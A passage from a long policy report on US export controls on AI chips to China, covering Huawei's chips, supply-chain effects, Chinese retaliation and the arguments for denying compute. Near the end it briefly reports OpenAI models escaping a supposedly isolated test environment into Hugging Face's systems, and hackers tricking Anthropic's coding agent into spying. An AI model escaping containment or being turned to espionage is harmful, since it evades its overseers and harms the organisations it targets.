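The company's attempts to use Huawei's chips support him. According to Epoch AI, Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, reported that Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still served users mostly on Western hardware.

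Software was a large part of the trouble. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA, is much less mature. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as poorly documented and prone to bugs, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them.

DeepSeek has since made progress in running finished models. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, TechNode reports in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. The company published the code it uses for this, which should help other Chinese firms and reveal faults that Huawei can fix.

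Huawei designed the 950 for this work. Processing a user's prompt takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory speed, because the chip can process many words together. Huawei sells the 950PR, which has slower memory with a bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes a second, for that stage. Generating the answer depends more on memory speed, so Huawei sells the 950DT, with 4,000 gigabytes a second, for that stage. The 950DT can generate text for a single user about as fast as Nvidia's H20, which has the same bandwidth. The 950PR would be only two-fifths as fast.

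Hardware faults also disrupt serving users less than they disrupt training. If one chip fails while serving users, a few people wait longer for an answer, but a fault during training can stop thousands of chips. DeepSeek's announcement is evidence that Huawei can replace Nvidia for some purposes, but training a leading model is a harder test.

Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on a domestic cluster of 50,000 accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is technically plausible. If the claim is true, Chinese firms have at least passed the stage at which R2 failed, though a model's size is a poor guide to its quality.

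### Did the controls create China's open models?

Many Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, publish their models' weights so that anyone can run and adapt them. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) suggests that American restrictions encouraged this. That is plausible, since firms that might lose access to foreign systems have a reason to prefer models they can run themselves. A developer without enough chips to serve the public also gives up less by letting others run its model.

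The researchers tested the idea on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They counted how often people "forked" a repository, or made their own copy of a project, in the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For projects related to language models, weekly forks rose by 0.143 per repository in the series they associate with China and by 0.012 in the American series. They also compared these projects with unrelated software to account for general changes in how much each country's programmers used the site.

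The study's main weakness is that it identified Chinese users by the time of day. It counted forks in the first eighteen hours of the day towards China and those in the last six towards the United States. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's records normally are, the Chinese series includes the whole European working day. A programmer in New York who copied a project at ten in the morning would also count as Chinese. The unequal hours alone wouldn't produce a twelvefold difference, but the result may partly reflect activity in Europe and India.

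Another problem is that the comparison covers five weeks around each event, and other things happened in those weeks. The image generator Stable Diffusion appeared thirteen days after the CHIPS Act, and DeepSeek released V3 less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule. Either release could have set off a wave of copying on its own. The CHIPS Act is also an odd choice, since it mainly subsidised American factories. If the windows run five weeks in each direction, the weeks after the Act also overlap with the weeks before the October 2022 rule.

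Jin and colleagues also found that Chinese researchers wrote more papers on saving computing power after 2022, relative to American researchers. But they compared numbers of papers, and Chinese output in AI was rising anyway, so the share of Chinese AI papers that were on this subject would have been a better measure.

The researchers write only that containment is "associated with" the open ecosystem, and they note that both governments promoted open-source AI before the chip controls. A stronger test would compare Chinese labs that had stockpiled Nvidia chips with similar labs that hadn't, to see which published more of their models. For now, the controls are one reasonable explanation among several. Another is that publishing a model is a good way for a little-known company to win users abroad.

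### What would have happened without the controls?

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how many chips Chinese firms would have bought without them. Their reported orders for more than two million H200s in 2026 give a rough idea. Those chips would have added about three-quarters to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total computing power, and could have cut a sevenfold American lead to about fourfold. Real demand may have been lower than the orders suggest, since buyers often order more than they need during a shortage, or higher, since without controls Chinese firms would also have wanted Blackwell and Rubin chips.

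CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, similarly calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Nvidia's actual licensed sales in the quarter to October were $2.4 billion, which probably amounted to around 100,000 chips.

Several factors obscure the effect of the controls, some making them look weaker and one making them look stronger. Stockpiled memory and chipmaking tools make the controls look weaker than they will be once the stocks run out. Smuggling also makes them look weaker for as long as it continues. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Beijing's own import limits make the controls look stronger, because they reduce China's purchases of chips that the United States would have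 allowed.

The largest unknown is how much computing power Chinese firms rent. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, providers don't publish this figure and aren't known to report it to the US government. The issue became urgent in the summer of 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) says the release prompted a year's worth of policy debate in a single news cycle. A US agency then began mapping how Chinese firms legally rent Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

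Chinese developers can also train their models on the answers of American ones, a technique called distillation. The quality of a Chinese model therefore partly reflects computing power that American companies paid for. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt distillation and tighten access to chips, and it has an interest in both because it competes with the Chinese labs.

#### The effect of policy on Chinese production

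The controls may change how fast China builds its own industry, which is the hardest part of the problem. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects the 2030 ratio of computing power installed in the United States to the total available to Chinese firms under two scenarios. In the looser scenario, Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the stricter one, the United States enforces its limits on renting and smuggling and stops licensing H200s.

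| US policy | Chinese chip production grows slowly | Chinese chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Looser | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Stricter | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

In each column of the table, strict controls increase the American lead. But Huang and others argue that strict controls would make Chinese production grow quickly. If they are entirely right, the choice is between strict controls with fast Chinese growth and looser controls with slower growth. These are the top-left and bottom-right cells of the table, and the American lead is 5 to 1 in both.

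They probably aren't entirely right. China was already spending heavily on self-sufficiency, and money doesn't quickly solve problems with memory yields or lithography. Even if Chinese memory production grows at a rate Epoch AI considers optimistic, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, compared with nearly 100 million for Nvidia in 2028. Still, anyone who claims the controls have had a large effect has to say how much of China's industry would exist without them.

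### Slow success or failure

People who think the controls work slowly and people who think they have failed can explain most of the evidence so far equally well. They should expect different things by the end of 2027:

| Evidence | If the controls work slowly | If they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output after its foreign memory runs out | Falls to about 2% of Nvidia's or less | Stays near 4% |
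| Training on Chinese chips | Labs still use Nvidia's for their best models | Several labs train leading models entirely on domestic chips |
| American lead in computing power, counting rented chips | Grows towards Rhodium Group's strict estimate of 12 to 1 | Stays near 6 or 7 to 1 |
| Lag of Chinese models | Grows well past nine months | Returns to four to six months |

The first row is the clearest test, because Epoch AI has published its forecast and the stockpile should run out soon. Smuggled memory could distort the result, so researchers would need to take Huawei's chips apart to see who made the memory. A teardown has already identified Samsung and SK Hynix parts in the 910C.

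Most people will watch the lag of Chinese models, but it will be difficult to interpret. In November 2026 the United States restricted rented chips and acted against a major suspected smuggling network, while a crackdown on distillation was also under way. If the lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell which of these caused it. Any effect on the lag will also be delayed, since models released early that year will have used chips their developers already had.

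The evidence could also be mixed. The American lead in computing power might double while Chinese models stay six months behind, even without distillation. The controls would then have denied China chips without holding back its models, and their defenders would have to argue that the controls limit how widely China can use its AI.

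## What do the controls do to global supply chains?

Export controls also affect companies and countries that are not their targets. American firms lose sales, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea have to choose whose orders to fill first, and Chinese officials respond with restrictions of their own. The AI boom has hidden much of the cost so far, because a company that loses a Chinese customer for scarce AI hardware can usually find another buyer.

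### What American suppliers lose

Nvidia's H20 shows how expensive a change in export controls can be. The company designed the chip for Chinese customers under the 2023 limits, and few buyers elsewhere wanted it when the US government began requiring an export licence in April 2025. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, about a tenth of its revenue that quarter, for unsold chips and parts it had committed to buy. It also lost $2.5 billion of H20 sales that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion in the next. If officials had set the stricter limit in 2023, Nvidia would still have lost the sales but wouldn't have been left with the stock.

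Licensed H200 sales have since recovered only a little of this business. In the third quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of Hopper products to China, about 2% of its $115.8 billion total revenue. China and Hong Kong had supplied 13% of revenue in the fiscal year to January 2025. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, said there were no current plans for further shipments, according to Reuters. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the next quarter, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*. That forecast includes no licensed Hopper sales.

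Nvidia may have much more business in China below the control line than above it. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) cites an earlier Reuters report that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to export. At list prices they would cost over $35 billion, twice Nvidia's total Chinese revenue in the year to January 2025. But these are only orders, and in September 2025 China's internet regulator told companies not to buy a similar card, the RTX Pro 6000D.

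The threat of controls at first increased sales of chipmaking tools, because Chinese factories bought machines while they still could. The industry association SEMI put Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment at about $28 billion in 2022 and nearly $50 billion in 2024. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that five leading toolmakers sold $38 billion of equipment to China in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. Some of these purchases replaced later ones, since a factory with a stockpile has less to buy.

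#### Studies of the wider industry

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, looked at American companies that were selling to Chinese firms when the US government restricted those firms. In the weeks around the announcements, the suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to what the market would predict, a combined loss of $130 billion in market value. Their profits and employment later fell too. The suppliers also dropped some unrestricted Chinese customers, and the study found no sign that they replaced the lost customers with new ones at home or in friendly countries.

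The share-price result measures what investors expected, and most of the controls in the study came before the AI boom. Nvidia has since had no trouble finding other customers. A company that makes ordinary components for Chinese phone makers may find it much harder, so the study is probably a better guide to the typical supplier than to Nvidia.

Evidence about research spending is weaker. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year if they lost the whole Chinese market. It expected research spending to fall by $14 billion, or 24%. That cut is 18% of the lost sales, close to the share of revenue that American chip firms normally spend on research, so the estimate seems to assume that research spending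 falls in proportion to sales.

That assumption is reasonable for a company whose total sales are falling, but few AI chip firms are in that position. Nvidia's operating expenses, most of which pay for research, rose by 57% in the year to October 2026 while it sold little to China. The think tank's scenario also goes much further than current policy, because most chips sold to China are ordinary ones that need no licence.

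### Who waits when chips are scarce

Selling a chip to China can deprive an American customer of one if factories are at capacity. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to estimate how often this would happen with Nvidia's H200. Its paper *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) treats chips in stock separately from chips not yet made.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025. Worldwide sales of the H100 and H200 had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, so IFP found only weak evidence that exporting the stock would cause a shortage for American buyers. It couldn't rule out a shortage, because American customers might want the chips at the price offered to China, reportedly about $27,000 each. The cost of renting an H200 also rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during 2025, which is unusual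 for an ageing chip.

Newly made H200s are different because they use the same high-bandwidth memory as Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip. An H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight. If memory makers can't increase their output, every six stacks that go into an H200 are unavailable for B200s:

100,000 × 6/8 = 75,000 B200s delayed

The B200 is also faster. It performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H200, so American customers lose more computing power than China gains:

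(0.75 × 4,500) / 1,979 ≈ 1.7

IFP presents these figures as a maximum because they are based on the assumption that the supply of memory is completely fixed. That was nearly true in early 2026. All three main memory makers had sold their output for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two-thirds of demand. TSMC's packaging lines were also full. The most convincing evidence is that in March, while waiting for Chinese officials to approve imports, Nvidia reportedly stopped making H200s and used the capacity for Rubin chips instead.

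#### What changes if supply can grow

Suppose memory makers respond to Chinese orders by producing more, and that this extra output supplies a share *s* of the memory those orders need. The effect on American customers then shrinks:

B200s delayed = 75,000 × (1 − *s*)

American computing power lost / Chinese computing power gained ≈ 1.7 × (1 − *s*)

If new production covers half of the extra demand, the number of delayed B200s falls to 37,500, and Americans lose less computing power than China gains. The loss and the gain are equal when *s* is about 41%. If new production covers all of the extra demand, exports take no chips from American buyers, and Nvidia earns more revenue.

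The share should rise over time, because high prices give memory makers a reason to build factories. Samsung planned to expand its high-bandwidth memory capacity by nearly 50% by the end of 2026, although mostly for a newer generation. IFP didn't expect new SK Hynix and Micron factories to reach mass production before 2027. Its estimate is therefore a reasonable worst case for 2026, but not a reliable one for 2028.

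Direct competition for memory stacks will also fade as Nvidia moves to Rubin, which needs a newer generation of memory. Making fewer H200s could then allow more Rubins only after a memory maker changed what it produces, which takes longer than moving finished stacks from one Nvidia product to another.

Nvidia made roughly 250,000 new H200s for China in early 2026. Making them could have delayed as many as 187,500 B200s, based on IFP's ratio. Some of the H200s may not have reached a Chinese data centre.

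### Why Chinese buyers are still waiting

In early November 2026, about 600,000 H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in a Reuters story on AsiaOne. US officials had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Chinese officials had not approved large imports into the mainland. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 chips.

The estimated stockpile of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $27,000 each, the chips would be worth $16 billion, but Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales would cover only about 90,000. Either Nvidia recorded most of the sales in other quarters, or it hasn't recorded them yet, or the estimate is too high.

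Using the chips in Hong Kong isn't an easy alternative. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most licensed chips must stay in Hong Kong, which can't power them. At up to 700 watts each, 600,000 H200s would draw up to 420 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers.

Chinese officials have a clear reason to limit purchases of Nvidia chips, because every purchase takes a sale from Huawei or another domestic designer. The Information reported in July that officials had offered companies limited numbers of H200s for training, and that total approvals could be fewer than 200,000. For inference, they wanted companies to use Chinese processors first. This division makes sense if the aim is to build up a domestic industry, since Chinese chips are better suited to running finished models than to training new ones.

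Chinese AI companies pay more for hardware because of the controls. By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. At the licensed price, the eight H200s alone would cost $216,000. The difference reflects both American and Chinese controls, and much of it goes to middlemen.

#### Money and purchasing rules

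The import limits are part of a longer effort to replace foreign suppliers. In 2024 the Chinese government set up the third phase of its national chip investment fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. To give new suppliers customers, officials have also changed what Chinese companies can buy. Reuters reported in November 2025 that state-funded data centres had to use domestic AI chips, and that projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. Some local governments also cut electricity prices for data centres with Chinese chips, which helps offset the cost of the extra power those chips need.

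Chipmakers face a similar requirement. Reuters reported in December 2025 that officials were telling them at least half the equipment in new production lines must be Chinese. The rule wasn't public, and officials allowed exceptions where no Chinese tool was good enough, notably in lithography.

American controls made such rules easier to impose, because untested local tools look less risky once foreign suppliers may have to stop selling parts at short notice. But Chinese leaders were promoting domestic chips well before October 2022, so the controls probably sped up this policy more than they caused it.

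### What happens to suppliers in allied countries

ASML gained from Chinese stockpiling and is now losing some of that business. China's share of its system sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 41% in 2024, then fell to 33% in 2025. In January 2026 the company expected about 20% for the year. Its total revenue still grew from €21 billion in 2022 to almost €33 billion in 2025, because chipmakers elsewhere were expanding to meet demand for AI. Tokyo Electron showed a similar pattern, with China accounting for roughly a quarter of its sales in the year to March 2023 and about half in the spring of 2024.

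Chipmaking equipment companies such as ASML have probably gained more than they have lost from the controls so far, but they are more exposed than Nvidia. If ASML can't sell a lithography machine in China, it can sell it elsewhere only if another chipmaker wants to expand. The older DUV machines are also the ones Chinese toolmakers are most likely to replace with their own, so ASML could lose those customers permanently.

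Samsung and SK Hynix have a further problem because both own large memory factories in China. Samsung makes a large part of its flash memory in Xi'an, and SK Hynix a large part of its DRAM in Wuxi. In 2023 the US government gave these factories an open-ended exemption to import American tools, but at the end of 2025 it replaced the exemption with annual approvals. A memory factory takes years to pay for itself, so having to renew approval every year gives the companies a strong reason to make their next investment elsewhere.

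The ban on selling high-bandwidth memory to China has cost the two Korean companies less than it might have, because other customers want all the memory the companies can make. If the AI boom slowed, the ban would cost them more, because they would have spare memory to sell while CXMT, protected by the controls, supplied the Chinese market.

### How China has retaliated

China's strongest means of retaliation are raw materials. It produces nearly all of the world's primary gallium, used in radio and power chips, and most of the world's refined germanium, used in fibre optics and infrared lenses. It also dominates the processing of rare earths, metals essential for the strong magnets that lithography machines need to position wafers precisely.

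The table sets Chinese measures beside the foreign measures that came shortly before them.

| Date | US or allied measure | Chinese measure | Status of the Chinese measure in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Dutch limits on DUV machines | Licences for gallium and germanium exports | In force |
| December 2024 | US controls on memory and chipmaking tools | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
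| April 2025 | US tariffs | Licences for seven rare earths | In force |
| September and October 2025 | US Affiliates Rule | Much wider rare earth controls | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| November 2026 | US rule on remote access | Threat of countermeasures | Nothing specific announced |

The timing suggests retaliation for chip controls in several of these cases, but not all. The April 2025 measure was a response to tariffs, and the two governments were also disputing shipping fees that October.

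The mineral controls have some of the same weaknesses as the chip controls. Gallium and antimony are easier to hide than an accelerator, and a buyer in a third country can resell them. Reuters found in 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply after the Chinese ban. The US Geological Survey estimated in 2024 that a complete ban on gallium and germanium would reduce American output by $3.4 billion. That is less than the charge Nvidia took for unsold H20s, but the shortage would hit a few industries that have no quick substitute.

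Rare earths give Chinese officials more power because many more factories depend on them. The October 2025 rules would have required a licence for some goods made outside China if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. Officials would have reviewed applications case by case if the materials were for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, or memory with at least 256 layers. The rules would have given China its own foreign direct product rule and line around advanced chip factories.

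#### The truce over the Affiliates Rule

The US Affiliates Rule was meant to stop companies on the Entity List from buying through subsidiaries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) explains that the rule automatically restricted any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by listed companies. Their stakes were added together, so a supplier owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another was also restricted.

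This would have closed an obvious gap in the controls, but at considerable expense. Exporters would have had to trace the owners of thousands of unlisted customers. Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, expected to lose $600 million of revenue in its 2026 fiscal year. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected only 245 additional licence applications a year, which suggests that many suppliers would have given up sales rather than apply for a licence.

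After Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the United States suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, and China paused its October rare earth controls. Both governments later extended their suspensions by two months. The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) gives the same date for the Chinese suspension.

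China later extended its separate suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January. A ban on exports to American military users stayed in place, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

BIS introduced the Affiliates Rule to protect national security, but the US government temporarily suspended it in a bargain to keep mineral supplies moving. Unless BIS has listed them separately, subsidiaries of listed firms can again buy many goods that their parents can't. China has shown that it can get part of the US export controls suspended, which gives it a reason to try again. So far, the US has suspended a rule about ownership but kept its main limits on AI chips.

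#### Nexperia

The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, shows that the controls can affect products far from the leading edge. Nexperia makes simple transistors and diodes, many of which cost a few cents, and cars contain hundreds of them. Wingtech had been on the Entity List since December 2024, so the Affiliates Rule extended the restrictions to Nexperia on 29 September 2025.

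The next day the Dutch government used a 1952 law to gain power to block major decisions at Nexperia. It said it feared that the company's Chinese chief executive was moving technology and production out of Europe, and it denied acting under American pressure. Court documents later showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that the chief executive would probably have to leave if Nexperia wanted an exemption. A Dutch court suspended him in October.

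On 4 October China barred exports from Nexperia's plant in Dongguan, which packaged about 70% of the company's chips. Carmakers began to run short of chips within weeks, and Honda stopped production at a factory in Mexico. China began allowing civilian exports again in November, after Trump and Xi met, and the Dutch government suspended its order.

The company itself did not recover as quickly. Its European operation had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan in a dispute over payment and control, and the Chinese operation began looking for local wafer suppliers. The company had fabricated chips in Europe and packaged them in China, but the two operations were becoming rivals. This happened even though none of its products were nearly advanced enough to fall under AI controls.

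#### China's controls on its own AI

In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, a story on AsiaOne, reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft would exempt technology already public through papers or open-source releases and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

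The draft and the American rule that followed a month later treat remote access in opposite ways. Under the draft, a Chinese developer might need a licence to install a model in Malaysia, but could serve foreign customers with the same model from data centres in China. Serving them from China lets the developer earn money abroad while keeping control of the weights.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. The effect on supply chains is probably small for now. The controls will give China leverage only if foreign companies come to depend on Chinese models they can't already download, and those companies now have American alternatives that are at least as good.

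#### The response to the November rule

A Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman called the American rule on remote access "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

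The American rule took effect on 19 November anyway. Five days later, China extended its suspension of the gallium and germanium ban, which suggests it was not about to retaliate, but the extension lasts only two months. The truce on affiliates and rare earths ends on 10 January, the suspension ends on 27 January, and data centres with large Chinese customers need American licences by 17 February. Chinese officials therefore have several chances to respond without formally breaking an agreement.

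### Two supply chains or one?

China and the United States are not close to having separate supply chains that would let each keep producing AI hardware if trade between them stopped. Chinese factories depend on ASML's machines and Japanese photoresist, and Huawei has relied on Korean memory. American and allied manufacturers need Chinese rare earths and gallium, and carmakers could manage only a few weeks without one packaging plant in Dongguan.

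For now, the controls are better described as adding costs to one supply chain than as splitting it. An H200 bound for China goes from Taiwan to an American laboratory, incurs a 25% tariff, and may then spend months in a Hong Kong warehouse. Companies also hold larger stocks, pay lawyers to trace their customers' owners, and keep spare suppliers in case the American or Chinese government intervenes. Nobody seems to have added up these costs for the whole industry, and individual companies' figures omit most of them.

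A second chain is nevertheless growing inside China, mainly through new factories and data centres. This is a slow process even under strict purchasing rules. Suppose that Chinese chipmakers start with only foreign tools, expand capacity by 10% a year, and buy half of the new equipment from Chinese suppliers. After five years, the Chinese share of all their tools would be:

0.5 × (1 − 1/1.1⁵) ≈ 19%

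The real share is already above zero, and factories also replace old tools, so separation could happen faster than this. It will probably come first in inference chips, packaging and the simpler chipmaking tools, where Chinese products are already good enough for many buyers. Lithography and the best memory will take longer.

Much of this change would remain even if the controls were relaxed. A chip factory spends months testing a new tool before relying on it, so once a domestic tool works, the manager has little reason to test a foreign one. Even if American officials licensed every H200 in Hong Kong, Chinese officials could still keep the chips out of mainland China.

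## Is it wise to treat compute as a chokepoint?

Treating compute as a chokepoint can keep chips away from China and still be unwise. The export controls have left China short of compute, but they have also cost American companies sales and given Chinese officials more reason to build a rival industry. Whether the controls are wise depends on what the shortage is supposed to achieve and what else the controls cause.

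### A military and economic lead

The most common argument for denying China chips goes like this:

1. AI will largely decide which countries lead in military and economic power.
2. Compute will largely decide which countries lead in AI.
3. The United States and its allies can keep China short of compute.
4. Therefore, the United States should keep China short of compute if it wants to stay ahead.

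Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in President Trump's first term, warned a House committee that H200 sales would help China with nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, autonomous drones and much else (*Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, 2026). Feith, another former Trump official, calls compute China's "principal chokepoint" in AI in the testimony *AI and the American Dream* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, also opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

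Chinese developers provide some of the best support for the second premise. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, said the compute gap left at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Tencent's chief scientist, Yao Shunyu, named production capacity as the main bottleneck. Pottinger chose these remarks because they suit his case, but developers with investors to reassure have little reason to exaggerate their weakness.

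Some evidence also suggests that a lead in AI matters militarily. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a test in which British and American government institutes compared the hacking ability of the Chinese model Kimi K3 with that of the best American models. One part of the test used 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The most capable American models managed to run arbitrary code in about 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest American models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get the same results. Still, a general lead of some months can evidently be a large lead at a particular military task.

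A good reply is that armed forces don't need very many chips. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in May 2026 that China has "more than ample" technology for its national security (Fox Business, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has 'all the chips they need'*). Huang wants to sell chips to China, but he is probably right about this. Reserving just 1% of Huawei's 2026 output for the Chinese military would give it the equivalent of nearly 9,000 H100s. Export controls on supercomputers had the same problem, because weapons laboratories needed only a few machines.

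Chip controls also do nothing to stop hostile users of American models. In 2025 Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had tricked the company's coding agent into spying on roughly thirty organisations. The agent ran on chips that the hackers didn't have to buy, and it did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Denial is more likely to limit military uses that need huge amounts of computing power, such as running many thousands of hacking agents at once. It should also limit how widely Chinese companies can use AI, so the economic half of the argument is probably stronger than the military half. But the military half counts against the compromise of selling the chips on condition that the army doesn't use them. In *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China*, Lewis (2026) points out that BIS has no clear way to check such promises or to punish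 a buyer in China who breaks them.

### Time for safety work

Some people support denial because they worry about AI itself, whoever builds it:

1. Dangerous abilities usually appear first in the models of the developers with the most compute.
2. Other developers gain the same abilities later.
3. The leaders can use the interval to test their models and prepare defences.
4. Therefore, a longer lead makes everyone safer.

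In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make a careful case for the three premises, though they write about AI developers in general, not China. During the interval, which they call a "critical period", a leading developer could, for example, use its best model to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They are less hopeful about biology, where even an excellent model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one had designed. A few extra months are therefore more useful in some fields than in others.

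The third premise is the problem, because the leaders may use their lead to go faster. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) opens with the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, saying that "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and that losing is not an option. Feith argues that export controls fit well with light regulation at home. Neither proposes using the lead to develop AI more slowly or carefully. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants both to "rein in unlimited development" and to keep chips from China, so the two policies are compatible, but supporting one doesn't commit anyone to the other.

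A national lead also doesn't protect a company from its domestic competitors. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead of China and three American developers are within a month or two of one another. A developer that stops for three months to study a dangerous model will still be ahead of China but probably behind both of its American competitors. The lead gives all three time for safety work only if they agree to slow down together or the government makes them.

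There is certainly work to do with any time that controls on compute buy. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment it believed was isolated, and had reached the live systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Woodward and Rogoyski blame people for this, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and hadn't isolated the models properly. More careful testing might have prevented the escape, but more American chips would not have.

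Supporters of denial can answer that only a country that is ahead can take the time to be cautious. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to give up a lead lightly. But the safety argument then supports denial only if it is combined with rules at home. Without such rules, the leading country may simply use a longer lead to build more powerful models sooner. Denial could even make Chinese models less safe if a developer short of chips tests less to save compute.

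### The one input a government can withhold

The third argument for denial concerns what is practical:

1. AI depends on data, algorithms, skilled people and compute.
2. A government can't effectively withhold the first three from a country like China.
3. It can withhold compute.
4. Therefore, a government that wants to slow China's AI has to do it through compute.

Sastry and colleagues supply most of the reasoning. Pottinger admits that China has brilliant engineers and plenty of data and power, but he calls American access to the best chips an "ace card".

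This argument is sound but limited. It can help officials decide where to act if they have already decided to slow China down, but it gives no reason to make that decision. Officials also risk considering only policies that are easy to enforce.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed that the US government can sometimes withhold trained models as well as hardware. But a Chinese laboratory that loses access to an American model can still train its own, and only a shortage of hardware makes training much harder.

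### Selling chips to keep China dependent

Huang is the best-known opponent of strict controls. He returned as Nvidia's chief executive eleven days after the company announced his resignation, at Trump's behest, and told Congress in December that America is stronger when its companies compete within security limits. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes that he has put the value of the Chinese AI market at $50 billion, so Nvidia has an obvious interest in the answer. The argument deserves a hearing anyway:

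1. Chinese companies will buy American chips if they can get good ones.
2. Each American chip they buy takes a sale from Huawei, which needs customers in order to improve and expand.
3. Companies that build on American chips and software find it hard to leave.
4. Therefore, selling China good chips keeps it dependent and protects the American lead.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used this reasoning to defend sales of the weaker H20 in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025), he wanted to stop Huawei from gaining a larger share of the world market. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has put the argument more crudely, speaking of getting China "addicted".

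Culpium's *Steelmanning Trump's Backflip on Nvidia Sales to China* offers a more persuasive version of this argument. It treats China as many competing buyers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are private companies, and each wants the best tools it can get, whatever the Communist Party would like it to use. On this view, an American ban helps the Party by forcing reluctant companies to buy from Huawei, and they will then find faults in Huawei's software and help fix them.

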